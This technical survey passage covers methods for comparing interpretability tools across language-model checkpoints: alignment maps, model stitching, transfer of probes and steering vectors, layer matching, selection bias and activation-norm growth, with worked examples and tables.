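CKA returns a single number. To move a probe or a steering vector, a researcher needs an alignment map, which turns one model's activations into the other's. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the best map that only rotates or reflects:

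$$\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\ \sum_{i}\lVert y_i-Qx_i\rVert^2 ,$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the centred activations of text $i$ in the two models. Peter Schönemann published a general solution in 1966, which *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, cites. The researcher forms the matrix $C=Y^\top X$ and splits it by singular value decomposition into $C=USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $S$ is diagonal with no negative entries. The answer is

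$$Q=UV^\top .$$

This follows from expanding the square. Only one term depends on $Q$, so minimising the error means maximising $\mathrm{tr}(Q^\top C)=\sum_i s_i Z_{ii}$, where $s_i$ are the diagonal entries of $S$ and $Z=U^\top QV$. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the sum is largest when $Z$ is the identity, which gives $Q=UV^\top$.

The remaining misfit is $\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\sum_i s_i$. CKA uses the same matrix $C$, but its numerator is $\sum_i s_i^2$, and squaring gives the largest axes even more weight. In the topic-and-sycophancy example, the Procrustes misfit is 1% of the total variance, which is easier to notice than the CKA shortfall of 0.01% but still easy to overlook. If the texts barely vary along a trait, the corresponding singular values are close to zero, and sampling noise largely determines where the fitted rotation maps the trait.

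An affine map may also stretch, shrink and mix axes. Researchers usually fit it by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients:

$$\min_{M}\ \sum_i\lVert y_i-Mx_i\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert M\rVert_F^2,\qquad M=Y^\top X\,(X^\top X+\alpha I)^{-1}.$$

An offset accounts for the difference between the two averages. The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of variance the map explains on held-out texts.

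The penalty shrinks weak axes more than strong ones. If the axes are uncorrelated and the old activations have a sum of squares $v$ along one of them, ridge regression multiplies that axis's coefficient by $v/(v+\alpha)$. When $\alpha$ equals $v$ on the sycophancy axis, the map halves the component along that axis but keeps 99% of the component along an axis with a hundred times the variance. A steering vector that passes through such a map can lose much of the component that mattered for steering.

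### Stitching

Stitching tests whether one model can use the other's activations. The researcher runs a text through the lower layers of model $A$, applies a simple map $T$, and lets the upper layers of model $B$ finish the computation:

$$F(x)=B_{>m}\big(T(A_{\le \ell}(x))\big).$$

The stitching penalty is the prediction error of $F$ minus that of $B$ on its own. According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method for image networks in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak revived it in 2021. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that kernel alignment, the quantity CKA is based on, bounds the error after stitching. But the bound is on the error over the whole task, and a trait that affects only a few replies contributes little to that error.

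A researcher can fit $T$ either by training it until the stitched model performs well or by matching $B$'s activations directly. The choice matters a great deal, because with the first method $T$ can produce any input that happens to make the upper layers give the right answer. *How not to Stitch Representations* reports that distant layers of a classifier can often be stitched with high accuracy by the first method, and it favours direct matching as a compromise. *Model Stitching* (2023) reached a similar result unexpectedly. It had predicted that each layer would stitch only to its neighbours, because networks were thought to discard detail from layer to layer. It acknowledges that networks may keep more detail than people thought.

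*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes a more serious failure, which Smith and colleagues had also found. A stitched model can use image cues that neither original model had learned to use. It can then perform well because of what the stitching map learned, even if the two models have little in common.

### Carrying features between models

Chen and colleagues used stitching to move autoencoders, probes and steering vectors between smaller and larger models of one family. They fitted two affine maps at once, one in each direction, by direct matching, with an added penalty if applying both maps did not return the original activation. Table values are prediction losses on web text, where lower is better:

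| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | There and back to smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 3.62 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.53 |

The Gemma row shows that a map can preserve information in a form that the receiving model does not use well. Mapping activations to the larger model's space and back barely reduced performance, so the maps preserved the information. But when the larger model's upper layers processed the mapped activations, the stitched model did worse than either model alone.

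The carried autoencoders worked better than random ones but clearly worse than autoencoders trained on the larger model, partly because the smaller space has fewer dimensions, so a carried autoencoder covers only part of the larger one. In the Pythia pair, however, training that started from a carried autoencoder needed 30–50% less computation to explain around 90% of the variance. Across eight classification tasks, a probe from the 70M model, applied through the map without retraining, was about as accurate as one trained on the 160M model.

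Steering vectors transferred less consistently. Chen and colleagues tested vectors that make Gemma answer in another language. These worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results. In their GPT-2 autoencoder, features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred consistently, while features that respond to meaning transferred either well or badly. A sycophancy feature would probably belong to the second group, so it may transfer badly even when the map performs well on average. Chen and colleagues also fitted their maps on general web text, without chat-formatted conversations.

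Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes and steering vectors between three models from different families (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B). They fitted ridge maps on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts and used the separate transfer laws for probes and steering vectors. They tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, on all six ordered pairs of models, which gave twelve cases. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. The transferred mean-difference steering vectors had 44–93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, and in 11 of the 12 cases this share was lower than the probe's.

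This comparison is rough, because a share of AUROC and a share of steering effect are different quantities. The carried probes kept 65–79% of their separation $d'$, a measure that avoids AUROC's compression near its ceiling. In 9 of 12 cases, the probe kept a larger share than steering did. The 12 cases share three models, so they are not independent. The maps explained 48–70% of the variance on held-out neutral text, but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that part of the steering loss may come from the maps.

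Even within a single model, the best probe was seldom the best steering direction. In 55 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the range of near-best probe directions did not overlap the range of near-best steering directions. A researcher who successfully transfers a probe to another checkpoint has therefore usually not transferred the best steering direction.

The sentiment vectors transferred to Gemma from Llama and Qwen steered it about 70% as strongly as its own mean-difference vector, even though their cosines with that vector were −0.17 and −0.02. Most of the length of Gemma's vector lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment, so the cosine mostly compares parts that are irrelevant to sentiment.

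### Probes that failed within 1,500 steps

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether probes fitted to a model still worked as its training continued. In all three training runs, the probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. They also failed on models trained from a different random initialization, in all six pairs. Dingeto then fitted affine maps, without labels, on about 7,000 pairs of activations, each pair from the same input. The maps restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases.

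To find out what had changed, Dingeto repeated the repair in three of these cases with more restricted maps. Changes confined to one or four directions recovered almost none of the lost performance. A pure rotation recovered about half, and a map that could make non-rotational changes along 16 to 64 directions recovered nearly all. Only one of the three cases was a later checkpoint of the same model, so the even split between rotational and non-rotational changes is only a rough guide to what training does.

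This drift is far faster than Sturgeon and colleagues saw in Llama 3.3 70B, where truth probes hardly changed direction during fine-tuning. Dingeto trained models of at most 160 million parameters, and small models may reorganise more quickly, especially early in training. Size probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Duan found probes that failed, and maps that repaired them, in models of 2 and 7 billion parameters.

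Dingeto also produced changes that no map could repair. In one experiment, the training objective pulled activations towards their reconstructions from an explanation. The model predicted text as well as before, but even freshly fitted probes lost accuracy. In another, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with an extra objective that kept 64 chosen words readable from its activations, then continued training without that objective. Within 250 steps, the AUROC of refitted probes fell from about 0.99 to 0.84.

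### Whether a flexible map can hide a real change

The central objection to alignment maps is that a sufficiently flexible map could make any two checkpoints look alike. Using an affine map partly addresses this. A probe carried through an affine map is itself a linear probe on the new model, so with enough test data it cannot outperform the best possible linear probe on that model. An affine map therefore cannot restore information that is no longer linearly readable. A nonlinear map could, which is a reason to avoid one.

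But a map can hide other changes. Suppose training shrinks activations along the sycophancy axis, both signal and noise, to a hundredth of their former size. An affine map can multiply them by 100, so the probe works as before even though later layers now receive a much weaker signal. A Procrustes map cannot amplify activations, so the transferred probe's scores would shrink by the same factor and reveal the change. Dingeto's affine maps recovered about twice as much as rotation did, but we cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the extra stretching undid a harmless change of coordinates or compensated for traits whose signal had weakened.

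Substitution is harder to catch. Suppose sycophancy and politeness have a correlation of 0.8 in the fitting text, and training erases sycophancy but keeps politeness. With both axes scaled to a variance of 1, the best linear estimate of the missing sycophancy coordinate is 0.8 times the politeness coordinate. The carried probe therefore measures politeness, yet on similar text its scores still correlate at 0.8 with the old ones. It can't detect sycophancy in text where the two traits vary independently. Refitting would not expose the problem if the traits were equally correlated in the new labelled examples.

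If a map makes an earlier checkpoint's probe work on a later one, that is only weak evidence that the later checkpoint inherited its representation from the earlier one. The two checkpoints may just encode the same property linearly. Dingeto's maps worked between models with separate training histories, and Sadeghi and Becker's worked between models from different companies. A map between unrelated models is therefore a useful baseline, and the map between checkpoints would have to work clearly better to suggest continuity.

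Researchers can use controls to rule out some of the less interesting explanations. One control refits the map after shuffling the pairs, so that each old activation goes with a new activation from a different text. A flexible map will still fit the shuffled pairs to some extent. With 4,096 dimensions and 12,800 texts, ordinary regression on noise explains about 32% of the variance in the texts used for fitting. Once there are as many dimensions as texts, it can explain all of the variance, and Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations then gives every such pair of models the same score. On held-out texts, a map fitted to shuffled pairs should explain none of the variance. The shuffle has to pair activations from different documents, as Dingeto found with a similar control for probes. Shifting the pairing by one row left accuracy above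 chance because neighbouring rows often came from the same document. Shifting it by half the dataset solved this.

Another baseline replaces the fitted rotation with several hundred random ones to measure how well a probe scores by chance. That score can be surprisingly high when activations vary mainly along a few axes. Researchers can also apply a known rotation to a checkpoint's activations and check that the method recovers it. A method that fails this test would also misclassify a harmless rotation as a loss. Sadeghi and Becker list neither shuffled pairs nor random rotations among their controls. They did compare their ridge maps with Procrustes, which transferred probes about as well in 10 of 12 cases, so most of the probes' success did not depend on a map that could stretch the activations. They did not test steering through the Procrustes map.

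Fitting the map on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did, prevents it from learning the trait from examples chosen to display it. But neutral text may hardly vary along the trait, which would make the map least reliable for the direction it has to carry. If the carried direction then fails, the cause could be either the model or the map. Neutral text also contains polite and impolite sentences, so a map fitted on it can still replace sycophancy with politeness. Such a map would also pass the shuffled-pair and random-rotation tests, because it has learned a real relationship between the two models.

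Detecting a substitution requires test cases that separate the trait from related ones, such as polite replies that correct the user and blunt replies that agree with a false claim. Reporting the unmapped probe's scores next to the mapped ones helps detect fading. In *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) followed vision models through training with random projections that they never refitted. What these projections could detect sometimes changed differently from what a newly fitted linear probe could recover, which gives some support for keeping a fixed probe like the unmapped one.

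## Finding the corresponding layer

Comparing two checkpoints requires deciding which layer of the new one corresponds to a given layer of the old one. The layer with the same number may not be the right match, even when the architecture is the same, because training only rewards the model's final output and doesn't tie a task to a particular layer. Suppose blocks 12 to 14 of the old checkpoint compute whether the user is mistaken and add the result to the residual stream. If further training moves part of this computation to blocks 15 and 16, layer 15 holds the finished result in the old checkpoint but an unfinished one in the new.

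If the models differ in depth, the same layer number does not mark a similar stage of processing. Layer 15 is almost halfway through a 32-layer model but less than a third of the way through a 48-layer one. Numbering conventions also differ. Chen and colleagues record the residual stream before a layer's computation and Sadeghi and Becker record it afterwards, so Sadeghi and Becker's layer 14 corresponds to Chen and colleagues' layer 15. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes a similar mismatch in Pythia models, where a standard software option returns the last layer's activations after an extra normalisation step, but an intervention on that layer changes them before that step.

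### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a probe for sycophancy has an AUROC of 0.93 at layer 14 before further training. Afterwards, a refitted probe scores 0.85 at layer 14 and 0.93 at layer 16. The table also includes a source-by-target grid, which shows how the old probe from each layer scores, without refitting, on several layers of the new checkpoint. All the numbers are invented.

| Probe | Old checkpoint, own layer | New, layer 12 | New, layer 14 | New, layer 16 | New, layer 18 |
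|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Old, layer 14 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Old, layer 16 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Refitted at each layer | – | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

A developer who stays at layer 14 reports a loss because the score falls from 0.93 to 0.85, but one who picks the best layer again gets 0.93 for both checkpoints and reports no change. In the grid, every old probe works best two layers deeper, so the representation has moved deeper and is about as readable as before. The reported loss is still correct for a monitor installed at layer 14, which now works less well.

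The residual stream carries information forward, so a high score at a later layer is not enough to show that the representation has moved. For example, the old layer-14 probe might score 0.90 at layer 16 of the old checkpoint. The developer therefore needs a second grid, with the old checkpoint on both axes, to see where each row peaks when nothing has changed.

Cells that pair distant layers can be misleading too. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) reports a test in which probes were trained on early layers to tell a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, then applied to late layers of the same model. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the probes' error rate was under 1% on early layers and 86% on late ones, far worse than guessing. Fitting an alignment map for every cell would help, but two 32-layer checkpoints would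 need 1,024 maps, and each could hide a real change, as described earlier.

### Keeping the layer number or the relative depth

In an exploratory LessWrong post, Maruyama and Pace used layer 15 for 39 checkpoints from throughout training. They chose it because a harmfulness direction had its highest AUROC there in the finished Olmo 3 7B chat model. Using one layer assumes that the trait stays at the same depth. Choosing that layer on the last checkpoint also favours that checkpoint. If the best layer moved during training, earlier checkpoints are measured away from their best layer, and the trait will seem to strengthen more than it did.

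*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested whether a probe could read which task a prompt had assigned to which person, and used a fixed middle layer of Pythia models for part of this work. Choosing the layer in advance avoids deliberately favouring any checkpoint, though the layer may still suit some checkpoints better than others.

Comparing checkpoints at a fixed layer can also make a shift in where processing happens look like a change in the processing itself. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models at matched layers. At the last layer it used for steering, the tuned models' directions aligned 1.5 to 1.9 times as strongly with the output direction of the target word as the base models' did. A comparison at one layer cannot show whether instruction tuning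 strengthened the link to the output or whether the tuned models complete the same processing a few layers earlier.

For models of different depth, Sadeghi and Becker kept the relative depth instead. They used a layer about 0.44 of the way through each model: layer 14 of 32 in Llama and Qwen, and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. For two checkpoints with the same number of layers, either rule gives the same layer. The relative-depth rule assumes that models spread their processing over their depth in the same proportions. A sweep over ten depths supported this assumption for probing, but less well for steering. From three-eighths of the depth upwards, the AUROC for any model and concept varied by at most 0.04. However, the mean-difference vector for truthfulness steered Llama best at layer 10 and had only 73% of that effect at layer 14. For sentiment in Qwen, the effect was largest at layer 28, the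 deepest layer tested, and only 43% as large at layer 14. These percentages are approximate because the side effect they allowed differed from layer to layer. Still, steering every model at one relative depth could make a difference in the best depth look like a difference in how steerable the models are.

### Re-selecting the layer with the best probe

Another rule is to fit a probe at every layer of each checkpoint and keep the best layer. This can follow a representation that moves between layers, but it hides the move unless the researcher also reports the chosen layer. Ravulapalli and Chadha used this rule for their steering experiments. In Pythia-1.4B, steering vectors based on the probe's output corrected 1.9% of the model's errors early in pretraining and 66.8% at the end. Because the layer changed between checkpoints and the probe chose the target of each correction, they could not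 tell whether the probe had become more accurate or the model had become easier to steer.

The rule also assumes that the most readable layer is the one that matters for the trait. According to *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), this confuses where a model stores a concept with where a probe can best recover it, which may just be where the contrasting examples differ most in their wording. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) notes that a layer can score well merely because the residual stream still carries something a much earlier layer wrote. It recommends the layer where the probe's score for positive examples rises most steeply, provided that accuracy there is close to the peak. Jiang measured both probe accuracy and the effect of removing the probe's direction at each layer, using pretrained models of 130 to 410 million parameters fine-tuned on tasks such as tracking bracket depth.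 In every model, the probe was most accurate several blocks above the layer where removing its direction hurt performance most.

Easy tasks may have no single best layer. If ten layers all reach an AUROC of 1.00, the software returns whichever one its tie-breaking rule selects, as Jiang points out. A tiny change in the scores can move the "best" layer from 10 to 20 between checkpoints, and a cosine between the two selected directions would mix the effects of training and ten layers of processing.

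### The bias from picking the best of many layers

Picking the highest of many noisy scores also inflates the result. Suppose 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 0.85, and the researcher tests each on the same 200 texts. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times 0.15}{200}}\approx 0.025 .$$

The largest of 32 independent normal errors is on average about 2.07 standard errors above zero. Neighbouring layers tend to fail on the same texts, however, so their errors are correlated. If every pair of layers has correlation $\rho$, the expected score of the winning layer is about

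$$0.85+2.07\times 0.025\times\sqrt{1-\rho} .$$

That is 0.90 for independent errors and 0.88 for a correlation of 0.75, although no layer is better than 0.85.

This bias can create apparent drift between two equally good checkpoints. A researcher who picks the layer that scores best on the old checkpoint's test data records a score of 0.88. The same layer of an equally good new checkpoint, tested on fresh texts, has an expected score of 0.85, an apparent loss of 0.03. Reusing the old texts reduces the gap because some of the luck carries over, but the researcher cannot tell how much.

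The remedy is to split the labelled examples into training, validation and test sets. The researcher fits the probes on the training set, chooses the layer on the validation set and reports the score on the test set. Luck on the validation set then doesn't bias the test score, which on average equals the chosen layer's true accuracy. The choice of layer can still be arbitrary when several are nearly tied. Ravulapalli and Chadha used this split and excluded one of their older plots, in which they had chosen layers by test accuracy.

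With enough data, the bias can be negligible. Sadeghi and Becker, whose truthfulness test had 2,938 answers, first chose and reported their best layers on the same held-out data. They then repeated the analysis, using one half of the data to choose layers and the other to report results. The best layer changed in only one case, and their preset layer stayed within 0.006 AUROC of the best in every case.

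Choosing layers by their probes' training scores is riskier than choosing them by test scores, because a probe with more dimensions than training examples can fit those examples almost perfectly whatever the layer contains. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which applied truth probes to a series of fine-tuning checkpoints, kept every layer in the deeper 60% of the model whose training AUROC was at least 0.95. It checked those layers on held-out data before using the probes.

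### Matching layers by similarity

A researcher can also match layers without labels, by finding the layer of one model that most resembles a given layer of the other. Chen and colleagues did this with singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017. SVCCA starts from the same centred activation matrices, $X$ and $Y$, as CKA. A singular value decomposition, $X=U_XS_XV_X^\top$, finds the axes along which the activations vary most. The researcher keeps enough of these axes to explain, say, 99% of the variance and drops the weaker ones, which may be mostly noise.

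The second step is canonical correlation analysis. It looks for one direction in each model such that the texts' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. Then it looks for another pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until one model has no retained axes left. The correlations are the singular values of $U_X^\top U_Y$, where both matrices contain only the retained columns, and the score is their average:

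$$\text{SVCCA}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i .$$

Here $k$ is the number of axes in the model that kept fewer. The score ignores rotations and stretches within the retained axes.

Chen and colleagues computed it for every pair of layers in a smaller and a larger model, which gives a source-by-target grid for whole representations. They then fixed a layer of the smaller model and took the most similar layer of the larger one:

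| Smaller and larger model | Layer in smaller | Best match in larger | Same relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3 of 6 | 4 of 12 | 6 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 6 of 12 | 10 of 24 | 12 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 20 of 26 | 33 of 42 | 32 |

These are models of different sizes, not checkpoints of one model. Chen and colleagues also do not establish how much their later results depended on the choice of layer. One could also compute the same grid with CKA.

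The rule assumes that the trait moves with the bulk of the representation, whichever measure fills the grid. In the earlier example with a topic axis of variance 100 and a sycophancy axis of variance 1, the topic axis alone explains 99.01% of the variance, so SVCCA with a 99% threshold would discard the sycophancy axis before comparing layers. If training moved sycophancy two layers deeper and left topic where it was, SVCCA would still pair layer 14 with layer 14, and the trait would seem to have weakened.

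### Choosing by steering effect

The remaining rule is to steer the model at each layer in turn and keep the layer where the vector changes behaviour most. It suits causal questions, and it can give a very different answer from probing. At layer 28 of Llama, Sadeghi and Becker could still read truthfulness with an AUROC of 0.94, but steering there had about 2% of its effect at layer 10. *Stories in Space* (2026) chose layer 9 because its probes worked well there in every domain, then found that steering at a single layer did not change behaviour. The shift from steering was visible at first but disappeared within a few layers. Steering a range of layers together carried it through to the output.

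Trying every layer takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate text each time. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested a way to choose layers with less compute, the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate layer to see which words already score highest there. The paper compared the layers chosen this way with an exhaustive search over all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B.

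The rule assumes that a higher score means more of the trait, but near the output a vector can raise the score by promoting certain words. Yuan and Vlachos applied a steering vector at layer 13 of 16 in a Llama model that never recognised contradictions. When they applied it only to contradictions, accuracy on them rose from 0% to 100%. When they applied it to valid inferences, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the vector pushed the model to answer "contradiction" regardless. Selecting a layer by accuracy on contradictions alone would have favoured this one. If post-training changes how readily a model produces the promoted words, the best steering layer could move even though the trait's representation has not.

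### Whether the best layer moves during training

Direct evidence on this is thin. For post-training, the closest comparison comes from Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, who studied a style of explanation, the use of analogies, in seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. For each model, Xu computed a mean-difference vector at every layer, steered with it, and had another model rate the answers from 1 to 5 for analogy, fluency and relevance. Xu also recorded the layer at which the vector stops changing direction much from one layer to the next:

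| Model | Best steering layer, base → tuned | Layer where the vector settles, base → tuned | Best score, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 → 9 | 18 → 20 | 1.38 → 3.52 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5 → 18 | 26 → 28 | 1.36 → 3.90 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0 → 16 | 25 → 24 | 1.88 → 3.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 → 11 | 18 → 19 | 2.35 → 3.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 18 → 18 | 24 → 24 | 2.57 → 3.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 29 → 24 | 32 → 32 | 3.05 → 3.14 |
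| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45 → 25 | 48 → 46 | 2.67 → 3.20 |

The best steering layer moves by up to 20 layers, but the layer where the vector settles moves by at most two. The Gemma figures are little evidence of whether the best layer moved, because steering did not work at any layer of those base models. In the other four pairs the best layer stayed put or moved earlier, but Xu chose it on only 100 prompts. Xu's standard errors of up to 0.06 on 300 prompts imply errors of up to about 0.10 on 100, and on the main test, steering the tuned Qwen-2.5-32B at its best layer raised its score by only about 0.2. Several layers could therefore be nearly tied, and the jump from layer 45 to layer 25 may be largely due to chance. The more stable settling layers suggest that post-training did not much change the depth at which these models form the vector.

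*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed 37 early pretraining checkpoints of the 16-layer OLMo-2 1B. One set of probes classified actions whose moral meaning depends on context, such as giving the last loaf of bread to a hungry or a wealthy stranger. Once the model had learned the distinction, the best layer for probing stayed between 8 and 10 until step 36,000, after about 76 billion tokens, or about 3% of the finished model's total. In the finished model the best layer was 7, close enough that the difference may be noise. For words that are morally loaded in themselves, probes averaged about 95% accuracy across all 16 layers by step 4,000, so singling out a best layer would mean little. In a separate analysis of a 7-billion-parameter model, the best layer changed with the probe's random seed.

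*Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) probed 360 pretraining checkpoints and also found that the properties it studied were linearly readable in middle layers. This is stronger evidence for a stable region than for a stable layer. The pattern of accuracy across layers can still change during training. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that the accuracy gap between the best layer and the final layer widened steadily to 0.32 over the pretraining of Pythia-1.4B. Probing only the final layer would have missed much of the improvement.

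## Growth in activation size

The norm (length) of an activation vector varies between layers and changes during training, so even matching layers of two checkpoints can have activations of different norms. A steering vector or alarm threshold chosen for one norm can be badly wrong for another.

### Norms across layers

Each block adds its output $u$ to the residual stream $h$, which changes the squared norm to

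$$\lVert h+u\rVert^2=\lVert h\rVert^2+\lVert u\rVert^2+2\,h\cdot u .$$

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that addition alone tends to increase the stream's norm, because the norm falls only if $u$ points far enough against $h$. If all outputs had the same length and were perpendicular to the stream, the norm would grow with the square root of the number of layers, but real growth is often exponential. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) credits this finding to Heimersheim and Turner and adds that the matrices writing to the stream grow at a similar rate. At 4.5% per layer, for example, the norm would increase about eightfold over 48 layers.

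Growth in activation norm varies by model. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analysed, the norm grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B.

### Norms over training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that average norms in Olmo 3 7B vary widely over pretraining, especially at early checkpoints. Activations can also shrink during training. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) tracked the median size of a coordinate at one token position in a small model and found that it rose to a peak and then declined. To find out why, they continued training from a checkpoint near the peak. The median kept rising without weight decay. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also declined.

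Training settings can therefore change the norm independently of what the model represents. Earlier work, which Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Multipliers*, confirmed in their own experiments, found that the size of a weight matrix settles near a value proportional to

$$\sqrt{\eta/\lambda},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. A developer who changes either setting for a long further stage of training may change the activation norms too.

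### Why relative size matters

Each block divides the stream by its length before using it, so doubling every contribution to the stream would leave each block's input and the model's output unchanged. Velikanov and colleagues call this normalization symmetry. When they added trainable scaling factors to the weights without weight decay, this symmetry let the blocks' outputs grow steadily during training.

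The symmetry holds only if all contributions grow by the same factor. If only the early layers' outputs double, the later layers have less influence on the result. A steering vector is one more contribution to the sum, so its effect also depends on its size relative to the rest.

### Steering strength

Suppose a developer uses a steering vector of length 5. At a checkpoint where activations have a norm of 50, its length is 10% of the activation's. At a later checkpoint where the norm is 100, it is 5%. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation, adding it turns the activation by 5.7 degrees at the first checkpoint and 2.9 degrees at the second. Because the vector is smaller relative to the activation at the later checkpoint, the developer may wrongly conclude that training made the model harder to steer.

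Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found this problem when comparing Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They steered the models towards concepts such as Paris with unscaled mean-difference vectors. The effect appeared to rise steadily with model size, but the vector's length varied between 12% and 27% of the activation norm, with no clear relation to size. After they scaled the vectors and chose the layer and strength on held-out concepts, the trend was no longer significant, though a moderate rise remained possible. Changing the measure of success, or the way they chose layer and strength, also removed the trend, so units were not the only cause.

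The usual correction is to scale the push to a length of $c\,\mu$, a fraction $c$ of the target model's mean activation norm $\mu$. With $c=0.1$, the push has length 5 at the first checkpoint and 10 at the second. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use this scaling in all their transfer tests between checkpoints, measuring $\mu$ at the last token of the prompt.

Other studies define the unit differently. Sadeghi and Becker use each token's own norm, as does *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), so a longer activation receives a longer push:

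$$h\leftarrow h+a\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

According to *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), norms are nearly constant across generated tokens in most instruction-tuned models, so the two rules should give similar results there. Their results can differ more in Gemma models, whose norms vary more, and in base models.

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) scales its vectors to the length of the average activation, which can be shorter than the average length of the activations. For example, the average of two perpendicular activations of length 50 has a length of about 35. If training spreads activations over more directions, this reference length shrinks even when the individual activations keep the same length.

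Scaling a steering vector also discards the information in its original length. A mean-difference vector averages many individual differences. If these point in different directions, they partly cancel, and the vector is short relative to them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that this relative length separates datasets whose vectors steer well from those whose vectors steer badly. An early checkpoint might yield a short vector because it does not yet represent the trait consistently, but scaling would apply that vector at the same strength as one from a later, more consistent checkpoint. The original length, relative to the individual differences, is therefore worth reporting at each checkpoint.

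Steering with the same fraction $c$ can still disturb some checkpoints more than others. In Apertus-8B, a second model that Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied, steering towards evil with $c=0.5$ made the earliest checkpoints incoherent. They used $c=0.2$ for checkpoints up to 4.2 trillion training tokens and $c=0.5$ for later ones, so the effects before and after that point are not directly comparable.

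### Projections, cosines and standardised scores

Norm growth causes the opposite error in monitoring. The projection of an activation onto a trait direction is

$$\frac{v\cdot h}{\lVert v\rVert}=\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta .$$

If the activation norm rises from 50 to 100 while the cosine stays at 0.2, the projection rises from 10 to 20. The trait seems to have doubled, and a monitor with an alarm threshold of 15 now flags text that it used to pass.

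Using the cosine instead of the projection removes the effect of uniform growth, but not the effect of a shift that affects all text. Such shifts are likely because activations share a large common component. The *Primer* notes that even the activations of random tokens tend to point in a similar direction. If the common component has a length of 45, turning it 4 degrees towards the trait direction can raise every projection by about 3. *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) tracked average activations on fixed inputs across checkpoints of Pythia-410M, OLMo-2-1B and Amber-7B. In some blocks of each model, the average overshot and later receded or reversed, at different times and in different directions.

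Standardising the projection $s$ on neutral text at each checkpoint corrects for both growth and shift:

$$z_t=\frac{s_t-m_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $m_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of projections on a fixed set of neutral texts at checkpoint $t$. In the following invented example, the test text starts with a norm of 50 and a projection of 10, while neutral texts have a mean projection of 4 and a standard deviation of 3:

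| Change during training | Projection | Cosine | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.20 | 2 |
| All activations double | 20 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Only content unrelated to the trait doubles | 10 | 0.10 | 2 |
| The trait rises by 3 on the test text only | 13 | 0.26 | 3 |
| The trait rises by 3 on all text | 13 | 0.26 | 2 |
| Neutral texts vary half as much | 10 | 0.20 | 4 |

If the part of an activation unrelated to a trait doubles in size, the activation's cosine similarity with the trait direction halves, even though the trait component hasn't changed. The lower cosine accurately reflects the weaker trait signal that later blocks receive after normalisation, but it is misleading as a measure of the absolute trait component, which would still be the same for the same words.

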